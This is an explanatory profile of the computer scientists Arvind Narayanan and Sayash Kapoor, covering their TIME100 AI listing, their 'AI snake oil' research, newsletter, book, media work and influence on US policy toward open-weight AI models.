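# Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: the TIME100 AI list and their public influence

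## How did Narayanan and Kapoor become known, and why did TIME list them?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who study the limits of artificial intelligence and write about them for a general audience. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Kapoor was his doctoral student there until July 2026 and, according to his personal page, will become an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, in July 2027. Their best-known phrase, "AI snake oil", describes AI that does not and cannot work as advertised, like the fake remedies that traveling salesmen once sold. They used it as the title of their newsletter and their 2024 book.

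On September 7, 2023, TIME put Narayanan and Kapoor on its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Kapoor was still a graduate student, and unlike many others on the list, neither man ran an AI company or held public office. They had produced a body of research on technical claims that fail when outsiders test them, and they had the attention of journalists when ChatGPT made AI front-page news.

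People often call Narayanan and Kapoor AI skeptics. The label combines separate doubts about whether a given product works, how fast AI will change society, and whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The research that made them known is about whether products work.

### Two careers

Narayanan's early research was on privacy. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan, then a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, and his adviser, Vitaly Shmatikov, showed how easily someone could put names back. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008) they calculated that eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks, because hardly any two people have rated the same eight films at the same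 times. They then compared the Netflix data with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database and found two people's records. The biography of Narayanan in CXOTalk's *AI Snake Oil Exposed* credits this doctoral work with showing "the fundamental limits of de-identification".

At Princeton, Narayanan led the Web Transparency and Accountability Project, which studied how companies collect and use personal information. For its largest study, in 2016, Steven Englehardt and Narayanan sent an automated browser to a million websites and recorded the trackers running on each. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Narayanan reported that software which learns the meanings of words from web text also picks up biases that psychologists measure in people. The software linked European American first names with pleasant words more strongly than it did African American names. In his *Bio*, Narayanan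 counts this among the first work to show that machine learning reflects cultural stereotypes. He also co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning. He had spent more than a decade checking companies' claims about their technology before he turned to AI hype.

Before coming to Princeton, Kapoor had worked on AI at Facebook, Columbia University and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *About us*. He already had research experience, and his CV includes a January 2019 best-paper award from FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in computing. He met Narayanan through Limits to Prediction, a Princeton course that Narayanan co-taught. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* describes Kapoor at that point as a former Facebook software engineer who had just joined the university.

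### The snake oil talk

The phrase "snake oil" came from a whistleblower, Kapoor said in NDTV's *AI Snake Oil Exposing the Truth Behind Overhyped Claims*. In 2019, an employee of a hiring software company contacted Narayanan in confidence. The company claimed it could predict applicants' job performance from a 30-second video interview. The employee said the tools did not work, probably never could, and were snake oil.

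Later that year Narayanan gave a lecture at MIT, "How to recognize AI snake oil". Its slides sorted uses of AI by how well they can work:

| What the AI does | Examples | Narayanan's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognizing faces, transcribing speech, reading medical scans | Real and rapid progress |
| Automating judgment | Filtering spam, grading essays, detecting hate speech | Imperfect but improving |
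| Predicting social outcomes | Forecasting reoffending, job performance or where crime will occur | Fundamentally dubious |

The categories differ in where the right answer comes from. A photograph contains the information needed to identify the face in it, so more data and computing power bring better results. Whether a post is hateful is partly a matter of opinion, and no amount of computing will settle a disagreement between reasonable people. Whether an applicant will be a good employee in two years depends on things that have not happened yet, such as a bad manager, an illness, or a better offer elsewhere.

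People downloaded the slides from the MIT lecture tens of thousands of times and viewed Narayanan's tweets about them more than two million times, a response that surprised him, according to The Markup's *Decoding the Hype About AI* (2023). The line that spread was "It does not and cannot work," according to VentureBeat's *Princeton University AI Snake Oil professors say generative AI hype has spiraled*.

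Narayanan and Kapoor later based their argument on a simpler division between predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI forecasts what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to inform a decision about them. Generative AI, which includes chatbots, produces content such as text, images or code. Narayanan told Matsakis (2023), in *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’*, that most of the snake oil was in predictive AI. He reserved the term for AI "that doesn't work at all" and said it did not cover generative AI that merely fell short of its hype.

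Hiring software was Narayanan's standard example. He told Matsakis that there were no studies of tools that judge applicants by their facial expressions or the tidiness of their desks, because companies did not publish their data or let researchers in. The lack of studies is a good reason to distrust the sellers, but it cannot show that every such tool fails, and Narayanan described the wider charge as something he and Kapoor "very strongly suspect". He was more careful in a statement for The Daily Princetonian's *Prominent AI fairness advocates among Princeton AI luminaries*, where he wrote that predictive AI is "fundamentally dubious" but not all of it is snake oil, and that the problem comes when sellers hide its limits.

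### How hard is it to predict a life?

The lecture's direct evidence came from cases in which outsiders could check the predictions. One was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that COMPAS, which can use 137 pieces of information about a defendant, was right about 65% of the time. A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

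The main piece of evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest run by the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues. Researchers had followed several thousand children, most of them born to unmarried parents in large American cities around 2000. The organizers gave contestants data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables covering the child's birth to age nine. Contestants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been through an eviction, a layoff or a job-training program. The organizers held back some of the answers so they could score the entries fairly.

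Many of the 160 teams that submitted predictions used modern machine learning. The organizers scored entries on a scale where 1 was a perfect prediction and 0 was no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Salganik's team built a baseline from four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and a measure of the same outcome, or a similar one, from when the child was nine. The best entries beat it only slightly, as Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

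This is strong evidence against the popular assumption that enough data and a clever enough algorithm can predict the course of a life. It also gives reason to doubt the hiring company's claim, since the company had 30 seconds of video and the contestants had nine years of detailed records. But it was one contest on one dataset, and 4,242 families is a small sample for methods that work best with millions of examples. Some of what mattered may not have been in the surveys. Narayanan told The Daily Princetonian that the obstacles to prediction are "intrinsic" and unlikely to go away. The contest results are consistent with his view but can't prove it.

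### Errors in published science

Predicting people is hard, yet many published papers report that machine learning does it well. Kapoor and Narayanan found that this was partly due to data leakage, an error in which researchers test a model with information it should not have had.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month, and half of them usually are. Researchers test their model on 100 patients, but by mistake 40 of those records were also in the training data. The model gets all 40 right because it has in effect stored the answers. It gets 36 of the other 60 right, or 60%, so the researchers report an overall accuracy of 76%. A doctor who relies on the model for new patients will get 60% accuracy, which is not much better than the 50% from tossing a coin.

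Leakage can be harder to spot than a duplicated record. One study that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss tried to predict high blood pressure using data that included whether patients were taking drugs for it.

To see how common leakage was, Narayanan and Kapoor searched for papers in which researchers had already reported it in their own fields, rather than rerunning hundreds of models. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023) counted 294 affected papers across 17 fields. An earlier version, from July 2022, counted 329 papers. Because they could count only errors that somebody had noticed, the total can't be used to estimate what share of all such research is wrong.

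They also did one reanalysis of their own, on the prediction of civil wars. Political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better.

This study brought them coverage in the international science press several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so reporters already knew of them when they needed someone to check claims about it. Kapoor's list of press coverage, on a Princeton University page, begins with articles about the study in Nature in July 2022 and WIRED in August. The list has about two dozen items by the end of August 2023, and the subjects shift from errors in science to chatbots, exam scores and proposals to pause AI development.

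### The TIME100 AI list

Jacobs (2023), then TIME's editor in chief, describes the selection in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. The magazine's reporters and editors spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources, then cut the hundreds of nominations to 100 people. They interviewed nearly everyone they chose. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor in charge, said they wanted industry leaders, people using AI on social problems, and people outside the companies "who are grappling with profound ethical questions". Narayanan and Kapoor fit the last description, which is the closest thing to a stated reason for choosing them in TIME's accounts of its method.

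TIME divided the names into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. The full list in the Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, places Narayanan and Kapoor among the Thinkers, in a joint entry. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) has 97 entries because three pairs each share one. The cover showed 28 of the 100, and Rouse (2023), who wrote CITP's announcement, says both men were on it.

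TIME had business interests in the field. Jacobs disclosed that the magazine's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI startups, and that Salesforce, which Marc Benioff runs, had also invested in AI companies. The head of Salesforce's AI division was on the list. In its press release, TIME (2023) announced follow-up events with Meta and Intel as presenting partners, and both companies had employees among the 100. None of this shows that money influenced a choice, and financial influence would be an odd explanation for why TIME listed two academics who criticize the industry.

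TIME's interview with the pair was mostly about why people buy bad AI. Gilpin (2023), in *PU Professor and His Graduate Student Join List of Most Influential People*, quotes Narayanan's thesis that "broken AI is very appealing to broken institutions". Personnel departments receive hundreds or thousands of applications for a single opening and cannot assess them properly, so they are desperate for software marketed as able to pick the good candidates. He added that many of those who spread hype are also fooling themselves. Both men thought AI had done more good than harm. Kapoor said that their writing seemed critical because so few people had both the ability and the incentive to criticize AI, and that speaking up would be much harder from inside a company.

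In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak about AI's dangers. That month, TIME ran a cover about whether AI might end humanity. Its September list included Narayanan and Kapoor alongside Altman, Hinton and several other signatories.

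Narayanan and Kapoor thought the signatories were wrong. A week after the list came out, Narayanan told Matsakis that the case for urgent action on extinction was a "tower of fallacies". He argued that forecasts of imminent human-level AI extrapolated naively from past trends, and that people who direct AI to do harm would be a danger well before any AI that acted on its own. He also argued that the proposed remedies would concentrate power in a few companies, which would make every risk worse. Kapoor added that charitable funding had drawn researchers toward the subject, and pointed to more than $200 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. These arguments need their own support, because the difficulty of predicting a teenager's grades is very little evidence of what a much more capable AI might do.

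TIME chose both Hinton and Narayanan, who held opposing views on the most serious question in the field, so a place on the list doesn't show that someone is right. It doesn't measure how many people someone reaches either. Rouse quotes Kapoor thanking the newsletter's 13,000 readers that September, a far smaller audience than ChatGPT's. TIME's accounts of its method include no test of whether a nominee's work had changed a law, a product or a decision. The list's aim was also a little unclear. Jacobs called it a map of "power centers", while TIME's chief executive, Jessica Sibley, spoke of people "making the world a better, more equitable place".

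The selection is evidence of the pair's reputation. Well-connected reporters asked around for months in 2023, and enough people mentioned the two Princeton academics for the editors to include them, though journalists are likely to think of experts whom journalists call. The honor also generates publicity. CITP's announcement called the pair "sound, reliable and fearless voices", and The State of AI (2026), writing about the fourth list, said that such a list soon turns into "a few hundred pieces of corporate communication".

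TIME has published a new list every year since 2023, and neither man appears to have been named again. Kapoor's press list runs to November 2026 and includes his selection for MIT Technology Review's Innovators Under 35 that September, but its only TIME entry is from 2023. Narayanan's biography also cites the inaugural list.

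## How does their work reach the public?

Narayanan and Kapoor reach the public mainly through an email newsletter, which they launched in 2022 as AI Snake Oil and renamed AI as Normal Technology in September 2025. They started it to share their ideas with readers while writing a book. Within two days of posting the slides from his 2019 talk, Narayanan had received 40 to 50 invitations to turn them into an article or a book, according to the newsletter's *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*. He held off because he didn't think he understood the subject well enough. Princeton University Press agreed to publish a book after he and Kapoor had worked on the subject together for two years.

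Rouse reported in September 2023 that the newsletter had 13,000 readers. By July 2025 it had over 61,000 subscribers, according to the Substack page for Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil*. Kapoor (2025) listed over 65,000 in his October CV, and his personal page listed over 90,000 by November 2026. If the figures are right, the audience grew almost sevenfold in a little over three years.

These subscriber counts all come from Narayanan and Kapoor or from Substack, which hosts their newsletter, and the authors update them unevenly. In June 2026 they still had "over 60,000" on their "About us" page. The counts also include people who never open the emails and people who read them and disagree. In an endorsement on the Substack page, Ethan Mollick, who also writes a newsletter, calls the work level-headed "even though we don't always agree!"

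The newsletter's audience of ninety thousand is small compared with a national newspaper's, but it includes national journalists. Karen Hao, a prominent AI reporter then at The Atlantic, recommended the newsletter at a webinar when asked what books would give a deeper understanding of AI, according to a Harvard page on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* (2024).

### From a paper to a quotation

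Narayanan and Kapoor published 21 posts in 2024, about one every two and a half weeks, according to their *Sitemap*. At least five presented academic papers they had written with colleagues, and four were about their book. Others took positions in current debates, such as whether AI progress was slowing down.

Narayanan and Kapoor typically publish a paper first, then explain it in plain language in a post. They then apply the result to something in the news in an op-ed, and reporters who know the work call them for comment. The order varies, and their work on data leakage got press coverage before the final paper came out. A workshop on the problem drew more than 1,700 registrations. In 2024 Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 co-authors published REFORMS, a checklist to help scientists avoid such errors, and the pair introduced it in the newsletter.

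In April 2025, they published a three-page comment in Nature, *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science*. They argued that without clear protocols to catch errors, AI's growing role in science "could do more harm than good". Nature was a better place for this argument than a general newspaper because its readers include the people who would have to adopt those protocols.

Press quotations usually reduce an argument to a sentence. In 2024, a candidate for mayor of Wyoming's capital promised to let a chatbot run the city, and The Washington Post asked Narayanan about the risks. He compared the plan to replacing a car with a cardboard cutout of one: "the risk is that you no longer have a car." Narayanan told Hendrix (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, that he regretted the snark but stood by the substance. His fuller argument, which is much harder to print than the joke, was that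 politics is difficult because it is where a society settles its deepest disagreements, and that software cannot make those disagreements go away.

### The 78 election deepfakes

Their study of AI in the 2024 elections is one example. At the start of that year, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said that AI was amplifying it. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA language model, that the model would not cause a wave of disinformation, because the hard part is getting false content in front of people, and AI doesn't make that any cheaper.

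*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024, compared the two views with what had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor used all 78 entries in the AI Elections Project, a WIRED database of known uses of AI to make political content for elections around the world that year.

They sorted the cases by apparent intent. Deceptive cases included fake recordings of candidates saying things they never said, but not parodies, chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions, or speeches that candidates openly translated with AI.

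Half of the 78 cases showed no intent to deceive. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want to improve their material rather than make false material. A California candidate who lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read typed messages to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars to present the news and avoid government retaliation.

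In an earlier version of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that most of the uses were not deceptive. They later corrected this to half. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Of the other 74 cases, 35 (47%) were deceptive.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. The best-known case was a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and asked New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The call was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. The man who made the call said it took 20 minutes and $1 with AI, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

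The difference between $1 and a few hundred dollars hardly matters to someone who wants one fake, but it could matter a lot to someone who wants thousands. Making 1,000 different recordings by hand at $300 each would cost $300,000, compared with $1,000 at the robocall's price. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that extra supply changes little, because people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, and committed partisans in a polarized country already have plenty of such stories.

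Ordinary editing also produced much of the misinformation that people had feared would come from AI. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi saying that his opponent would not win. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the 2024 American election, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content.

This is good evidence that deceptive AI content in 2024 was less common and less novel than the headlines implied. It's weaker support for the second half of the essay's title, "Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem." The database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge it may have many gaps. A similar list that the German Marshall Fund started in September 2023 had 133 entries. The most convincing fakes, and those shared in private messages, are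 the least likely to be on either list. Narayanan and Kapoor also judged intent themselves, after publicly predicting the result.

A count of fakes also can't measure their effect. A video that millions of people saw counts the same as one that a few hundred saw, and the study included no survey of voters. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to "stir partisan animus" quite effectively. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that misinformation mainly works on people who already agree with it, but making partisans angrier is still a harm.

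The sample's 78 cases are also all from 2024, so they can't confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that better tools would not make AI disinformation more effective. In April 2026, The American Prospect published *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes*, in which Sarah Kreps of Cornell University warned that lawmakers would be "addressing yesterday's problems". A larger number of deepfakes would not refute the forecast, which is about their effect on voters.

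The essay spread quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan also posted it in their newsletter, and Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, put it on its reading list on December 13. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted its findings at length in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* and added that they matched his own analysis. Narayanan later discussed cheap fakes on a podcast from EFF, a digital rights group. All of this brought one analysis of one database to more people, but none of it tested the findings a second time.

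### Arguing about catastrophe

Newspapers and magazines have also asked Narayanan and Kapoor about catastrophic risk from AI, a subject further from their research than whether a product works. On November 8, 2023, The Wall Street Journal ran a two-sided debate, Seay's *Does AI Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity?* (2023), with the pair on the skeptical side.

In May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied to the statement on extinction risk in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that, judging by earlier technologies, whoever controls AI is a bigger danger than the AI itself. The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 WIRED op-ed, listed on Kapoor's *Public Writing* page, states its thesis: "Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence". Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything.

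Narayanan and Kapoor warned about misuse in the same year that they played down election deepfakes, but they were talking about different harms. In the deepfake essay, they described nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material as real dangers of AI. They also worried about the "liar's dividend", which lets powerful people dismiss genuine but embarrassing footage as AI-generated.

Editors like to pair them with people who fear an AI catastrophe. In November 2024, the magazine Undark brought Narayanan together with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, for *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). The hosts wanted to find common ground, which is probably more useful to listeners than a debate. Both formats make a view more prominent without showing how strong the evidence for it is.

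### A checklist for reporters

Most of the pair's writing criticizes claims about AI, but with their journalism checklist they tried to change how other people write about it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) published *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. They had analyzed more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, as they explained in AI Snake Oil's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*.

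The first pitfall is "attributing agency to AI", or writing as if software acts without human supervision. Their example is the claim that AI is "starting to take over repetitive tasks in classrooms, like grading", which hides the people who chose the software and decided how to use it. Other pitfalls include repeating a company's publicity, using too many pictures of robots, and playing down a tool's limitations. They criticized a 2021 Financial Times article on software that monitors students during remote exams for quoting almost nobody except the product's creators, although students, nonprofits and senators had all objected to such tools.

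UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, reprinted the checklist in *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for journalism educators, and the University of Cambridge included it in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit*. In 2023 Kapoor wrote a longer guide for the Columbia Journalism Review with two journalists, Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen. They advised reporters to question the data behind a claim and look into a company's labor practices, according to Princeton CITP's *CITP Researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*.

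So the advice reached classrooms and newsrooms. Finding out whether reporters now write differently would require comparing articles from before and after. The checklist includes no such comparison, because it lists mistakes without measuring how common they are. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't lose any goodwill over it. The New York Times and VentureBeat, two of the publications they criticized, both appear repeatedly on Kapoor's list of press coverage in the years that followed.

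### The book

Princeton University Press published *AI Snake Oil* on September 24, 2024, and a new edition with an added preface and epilogue a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor say they were surprised when their editor suggested a book for general readers, because they had only published for academics. The book's eight chapters cover predictive AI, generative AI, the idea that AI is an existential threat, social media, and the reasons that myths about AI persist. Kapoor has spoken about it at public libraries, bookshops, Airbnb, Fidelity and a NASA research center.

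The book did well with critics. Nature named it one of the ten best books of 2024, and Bloomberg and Forbes also included it in their selections for the year, according to the authors' newsletter post *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*. Elizabeth Quill began her Science News review, *A new book tackles AI hype*, by describing how she asked Google about oceans in the solar system that are not made of water and got an AI summary listing Enceladus, a moon of Saturn known for its saltwater ocean. She wrote that the authors "squarely achieve their stated goal" of helping people tell working AI from snake oil. In *Good AI, bad AI*, the Indian magazine Shaastra called the book serious "despite the clickbait title" and described the authors as positive about AI overall.

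The reviewer had a point about the book's title, which doesn't suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor see benefits in AI. Kapoor told Hendrix that both men were optimistic about some uses of it, especially in office work, and Narayanan said he was building AI-based apps to teach his children phonics.

Joshua Rothman made the most serious objection, in an August 2024 New Yorker article. He wrote that Narayanan, Kapoor and the philosopher Shannon Vallor were "deeply skeptical" of what today's AI can achieve, and added, "Perhaps they shouldn't be." Rothman, who had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, argued that AI already had the potential to reproduce a great deal of complexity, and that heavy investment would take it further.

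The book allows for this more than Rothman's remark implies. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder, with each rung a more flexible way of using computers than the last. The lowest rung is hardware built for a single task, and the highest so far is a model trained to follow instructions. They say nobody knows what the next rungs will be, or whether the ladder is a dead end. Still, AI's progress since 2024 has strengthened Rothman's objection as it applies to generative AI. The objection applies much less to predictive AI, where the obstacle is an unknown future rather than weak software.

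Alexya Martinez, who reviewed the book for *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly* in March 2025, complained that it concentrates on the West and does not "fully explore how AI impacts other countries". The complaint is fair. The book discusses workers in poorer countries who screen disturbing posts for social media companies, but many of its main cases are American, including an insurance company's pricing and false arrests after errors in facial recognition. Evidence that a hiring or policing tool fails in the United States may not show how a similar tool performs in a country with different records and institutions.

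### Two podcasts

Long interviews let Narayanan and Kapoor explain reasoning that a quotation leaves out. In September 2024, the week their book came out, they spoke to Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy. Hendrix mostly asked about the chapter on why AI cannot fix social media. Companies were selling language models to do the work of human moderators, whose job can be traumatic, and he asked why the pair were so certain that people would still be needed.

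Narayanan answered with the example of a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl after a napalm attack. Before Facebook removed it, the company's policy staff had discussed the image, decided to ban it, and put it in the training materials for moderators. Many people, including Narayanan, had wrongly assumed that crude software had flagged it simply as nudity. Better software would have removed it more reliably, because the dispute was over what Facebook should allow. Kapoor said that people would have to keep making such decisions for the foreseeable future.

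Narayanan and Kapoor conceded part of Hendrix's point. Kapoor said AI was already very good at detecting what is in an image, and Narayanan expected it to take over much of the moderators' work. But Narayanan said that users who think a platform has wrongly censored them need a person to hear their appeal, and that companies need staff who notice new kinds of speech that the rules don't cover. Hendrix, a friendly interviewer, also asked whether AI was distracting Washington from its real problems. This was close to the pair's own view, and Narayanan agreed. He said politicians were treating misinformation as a technical problem when they should be asking why people had stopped trusting the press.

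Narayanan appeared on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast, on October 9, 2026, to discuss AI as a whole. Klein asked whether AI is an "alien mind" or a new species that will change society so completely that comparisons with the past are useless, or whether it is "more normal than that". Narayanan and Kapoor took the latter position in their 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology".

The episode's title, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), resembles an argument Narayanan made on another Times podcast, Hard Fork, in April 2025. "Power is not just a property of the AI system itself," he said, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025). It also depends on the environment in which the system is used, which people control. On this view, a highly intelligent system has little power if people don't let it spend money or give orders.

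Narayanan said in a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul that treating AI as a normal technology is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. He published the keynote as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

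## Has their work changed policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor have advised governments since at least 2021, and in 2024 a US agency cited their work many times in a report on whether to restrict openly released AI models. It is much harder to show that the agency would have reached a different conclusion without them. Officials can ignore the advice they receive, and they can cite a paper to support something they already meant to do.

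### Advice to governments

Kapoor's October 2025 CV lists 18 pieces of policy input, 14 of them with Narayanan. In the earliest, from September 2021, they urged the White House science office and the National Science Foundation to include independent checks of performance claims in a planned national AI research infrastructure.

Much of the advice follows from their research. In 2023 they wrote a statement for a congressional forum on "the urgent need for accountability in predictive AI". In 2024 they and their Princeton colleague Peter Henderson briefed the Senate AI Caucus on predictive AI, and Kapoor also took part in AI safety briefings for the Senate and House caucuses. They gave two pieces of testimony to a New Jersey Assembly committee, one on deepfakes and the other on protections for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

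They have also answered formal requests for comment from several US agencies and from the European Union's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU AI Act. Kapoor has trained officials too. He helped give an introduction to machine learning at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, spoke to the Federal Trade Commission about generative AI on social media, and taught four courses on open-source AI at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, some of them for federal staff.

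This is a lot of access for two academics, but anyone can answer a public consultation, and one of those they answered drew 332 comments. Briefings and training sessions usually require an invitation, so they are better evidence that officials wanted to hear from them. The effect of training is probably the hardest to trace, since a regulator who learns to question a vendor's accuracy figures may do so years later without remembering who taught the class.

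Kapoor also co-wrote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which covers the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. His CV describes it as the work of 100 experts and names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first. Kapoor's participation shows that the organizers were at least willing to include a prominent critic of AI hype. With so many authors, his name on the report is not evidence that he changed its conclusions.

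### Marginal risk

Their work on open foundation models is the most likely to have influenced policy. These are large general-purpose AI models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Outside researchers can study these models closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' data to the developer. But a developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them, or see what people do with them. Users can also remove the safeguards, and doing so cost less than $200 for one of Meta's Llama 2 models.

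In 2023 many people were arguing that open foundation models were too dangerous to release, because they could help someone write scam emails or make a biological weapon. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors, including Narayanan, replied that these models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same information is already online.

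They set out six steps for measuring marginal risk, adapted from the way computer security experts analyze threats. One of their two worked examples is the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent:

| Step | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who is behind it | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
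| 2. Describe the risk without open models | People have long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram made over 100,000 such images with older methods |
| 3. Describe the existing defenses | The software runs on ordinary computers, so nobody can withdraw it, but platforms can take images down |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Users can adapt an open model to depict one specific person and share that version with people who have no technical skill; there are already real victims |
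| 5. Judge how easily new defenses could work | Stopping the spread of the general models is not feasible, because some run on a phone; cracking down on the specially adapted versions is |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Released models will stay in use even if later ones are safer, and abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here, so the method doesn't automatically clear such models. The method also shows where to act, and the researchers favored action against the adapted versions and the sites that spread the images.

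Their other example was software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged the added risk to be low because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They made this judgment in February 2024, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. AI has since become far better at finding flaws, so someone would need to repeat the assessment before relying on their answer.

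They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show on its own that open models make society less safe.

### The NTIA report

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on the risks and benefits of powerful AI models with widely available weights. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy.

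Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues made their case before NTIA requested comment. In *AI policy*, their newsletter's list of posts on the subject, Narayanan and Kapoor date their first policy brief on open models to December 15, 2023. The brief recommended considering marginal risk, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a later paper that Kapoor co-wrote. Kapoor also spoke that December on a panel at the launch of NTIA's consultation. NTIA published its request for comment on February 26, 2024, and the full paper is dated the next day. Narayanan, Kapoor and others then sent a response asking the agency to consider marginal risk.

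NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, cites the paper in 15 of its 286 endnotes. NTIA used it for points on both sides of the debate, including the harm from sexual images and the benefits of open models for research. It also quoted the paper on a weakness of open models, that their developers get less feedback from users than closed developers do.

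NTIA also based its analysis on marginal risk, and its wording was close to that of the response. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues had defined marginal risk as added risk compared with closed models or "preexisting technologies like search engines". NTIA excluded any risk that exists equally with closed models or with other products, "such as Internet search engines".

But it did not adopt the six steps. NTIA wrote its own test, under which a risk or benefit counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

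- It is greater for open models than for closed ones.
- It is greater for these large models than for smaller AI models and for other technology.
- It comes from future models, over and above what models already released can do.

The last condition reflects the problem that a government can't recall weights people have already downloaded. NTIA also weighed marginal benefits alongside marginal risks, which Kapoor and colleagues had said their framework could not do.

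NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government not impose any at that time, but collect evidence, compare it with thresholds of concern, and stay ready to act.

Two of the most telling citations are to a newsletter post, "AI safety is not a model property", in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model's safety depends heavily on how people use it. NTIA cited the post in its recommendations, where it told officials to consider whether they could better deal with a risk at a later point before harm occurs, for example by improving filters for scam emails or limiting the physical materials for making weapons. The post supports advice to the government, whereas many of the other citations support background facts.

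### Would NTIA have decided otherwise?

Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors probably affected how NTIA framed the question, given the timing, the similar wording and the number of citations. There is much less reason to think they changed its conclusion.

Many others gave NTIA similar advice. In a single endnote, it quotes 17 comments that urged it to consider marginal risk or something close to it, from Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and several civil society groups, among others. Comparing a new product with the alternatives is also an ordinary way to think about regulation, and NTIA's staff could have arrived at the idea on their own.

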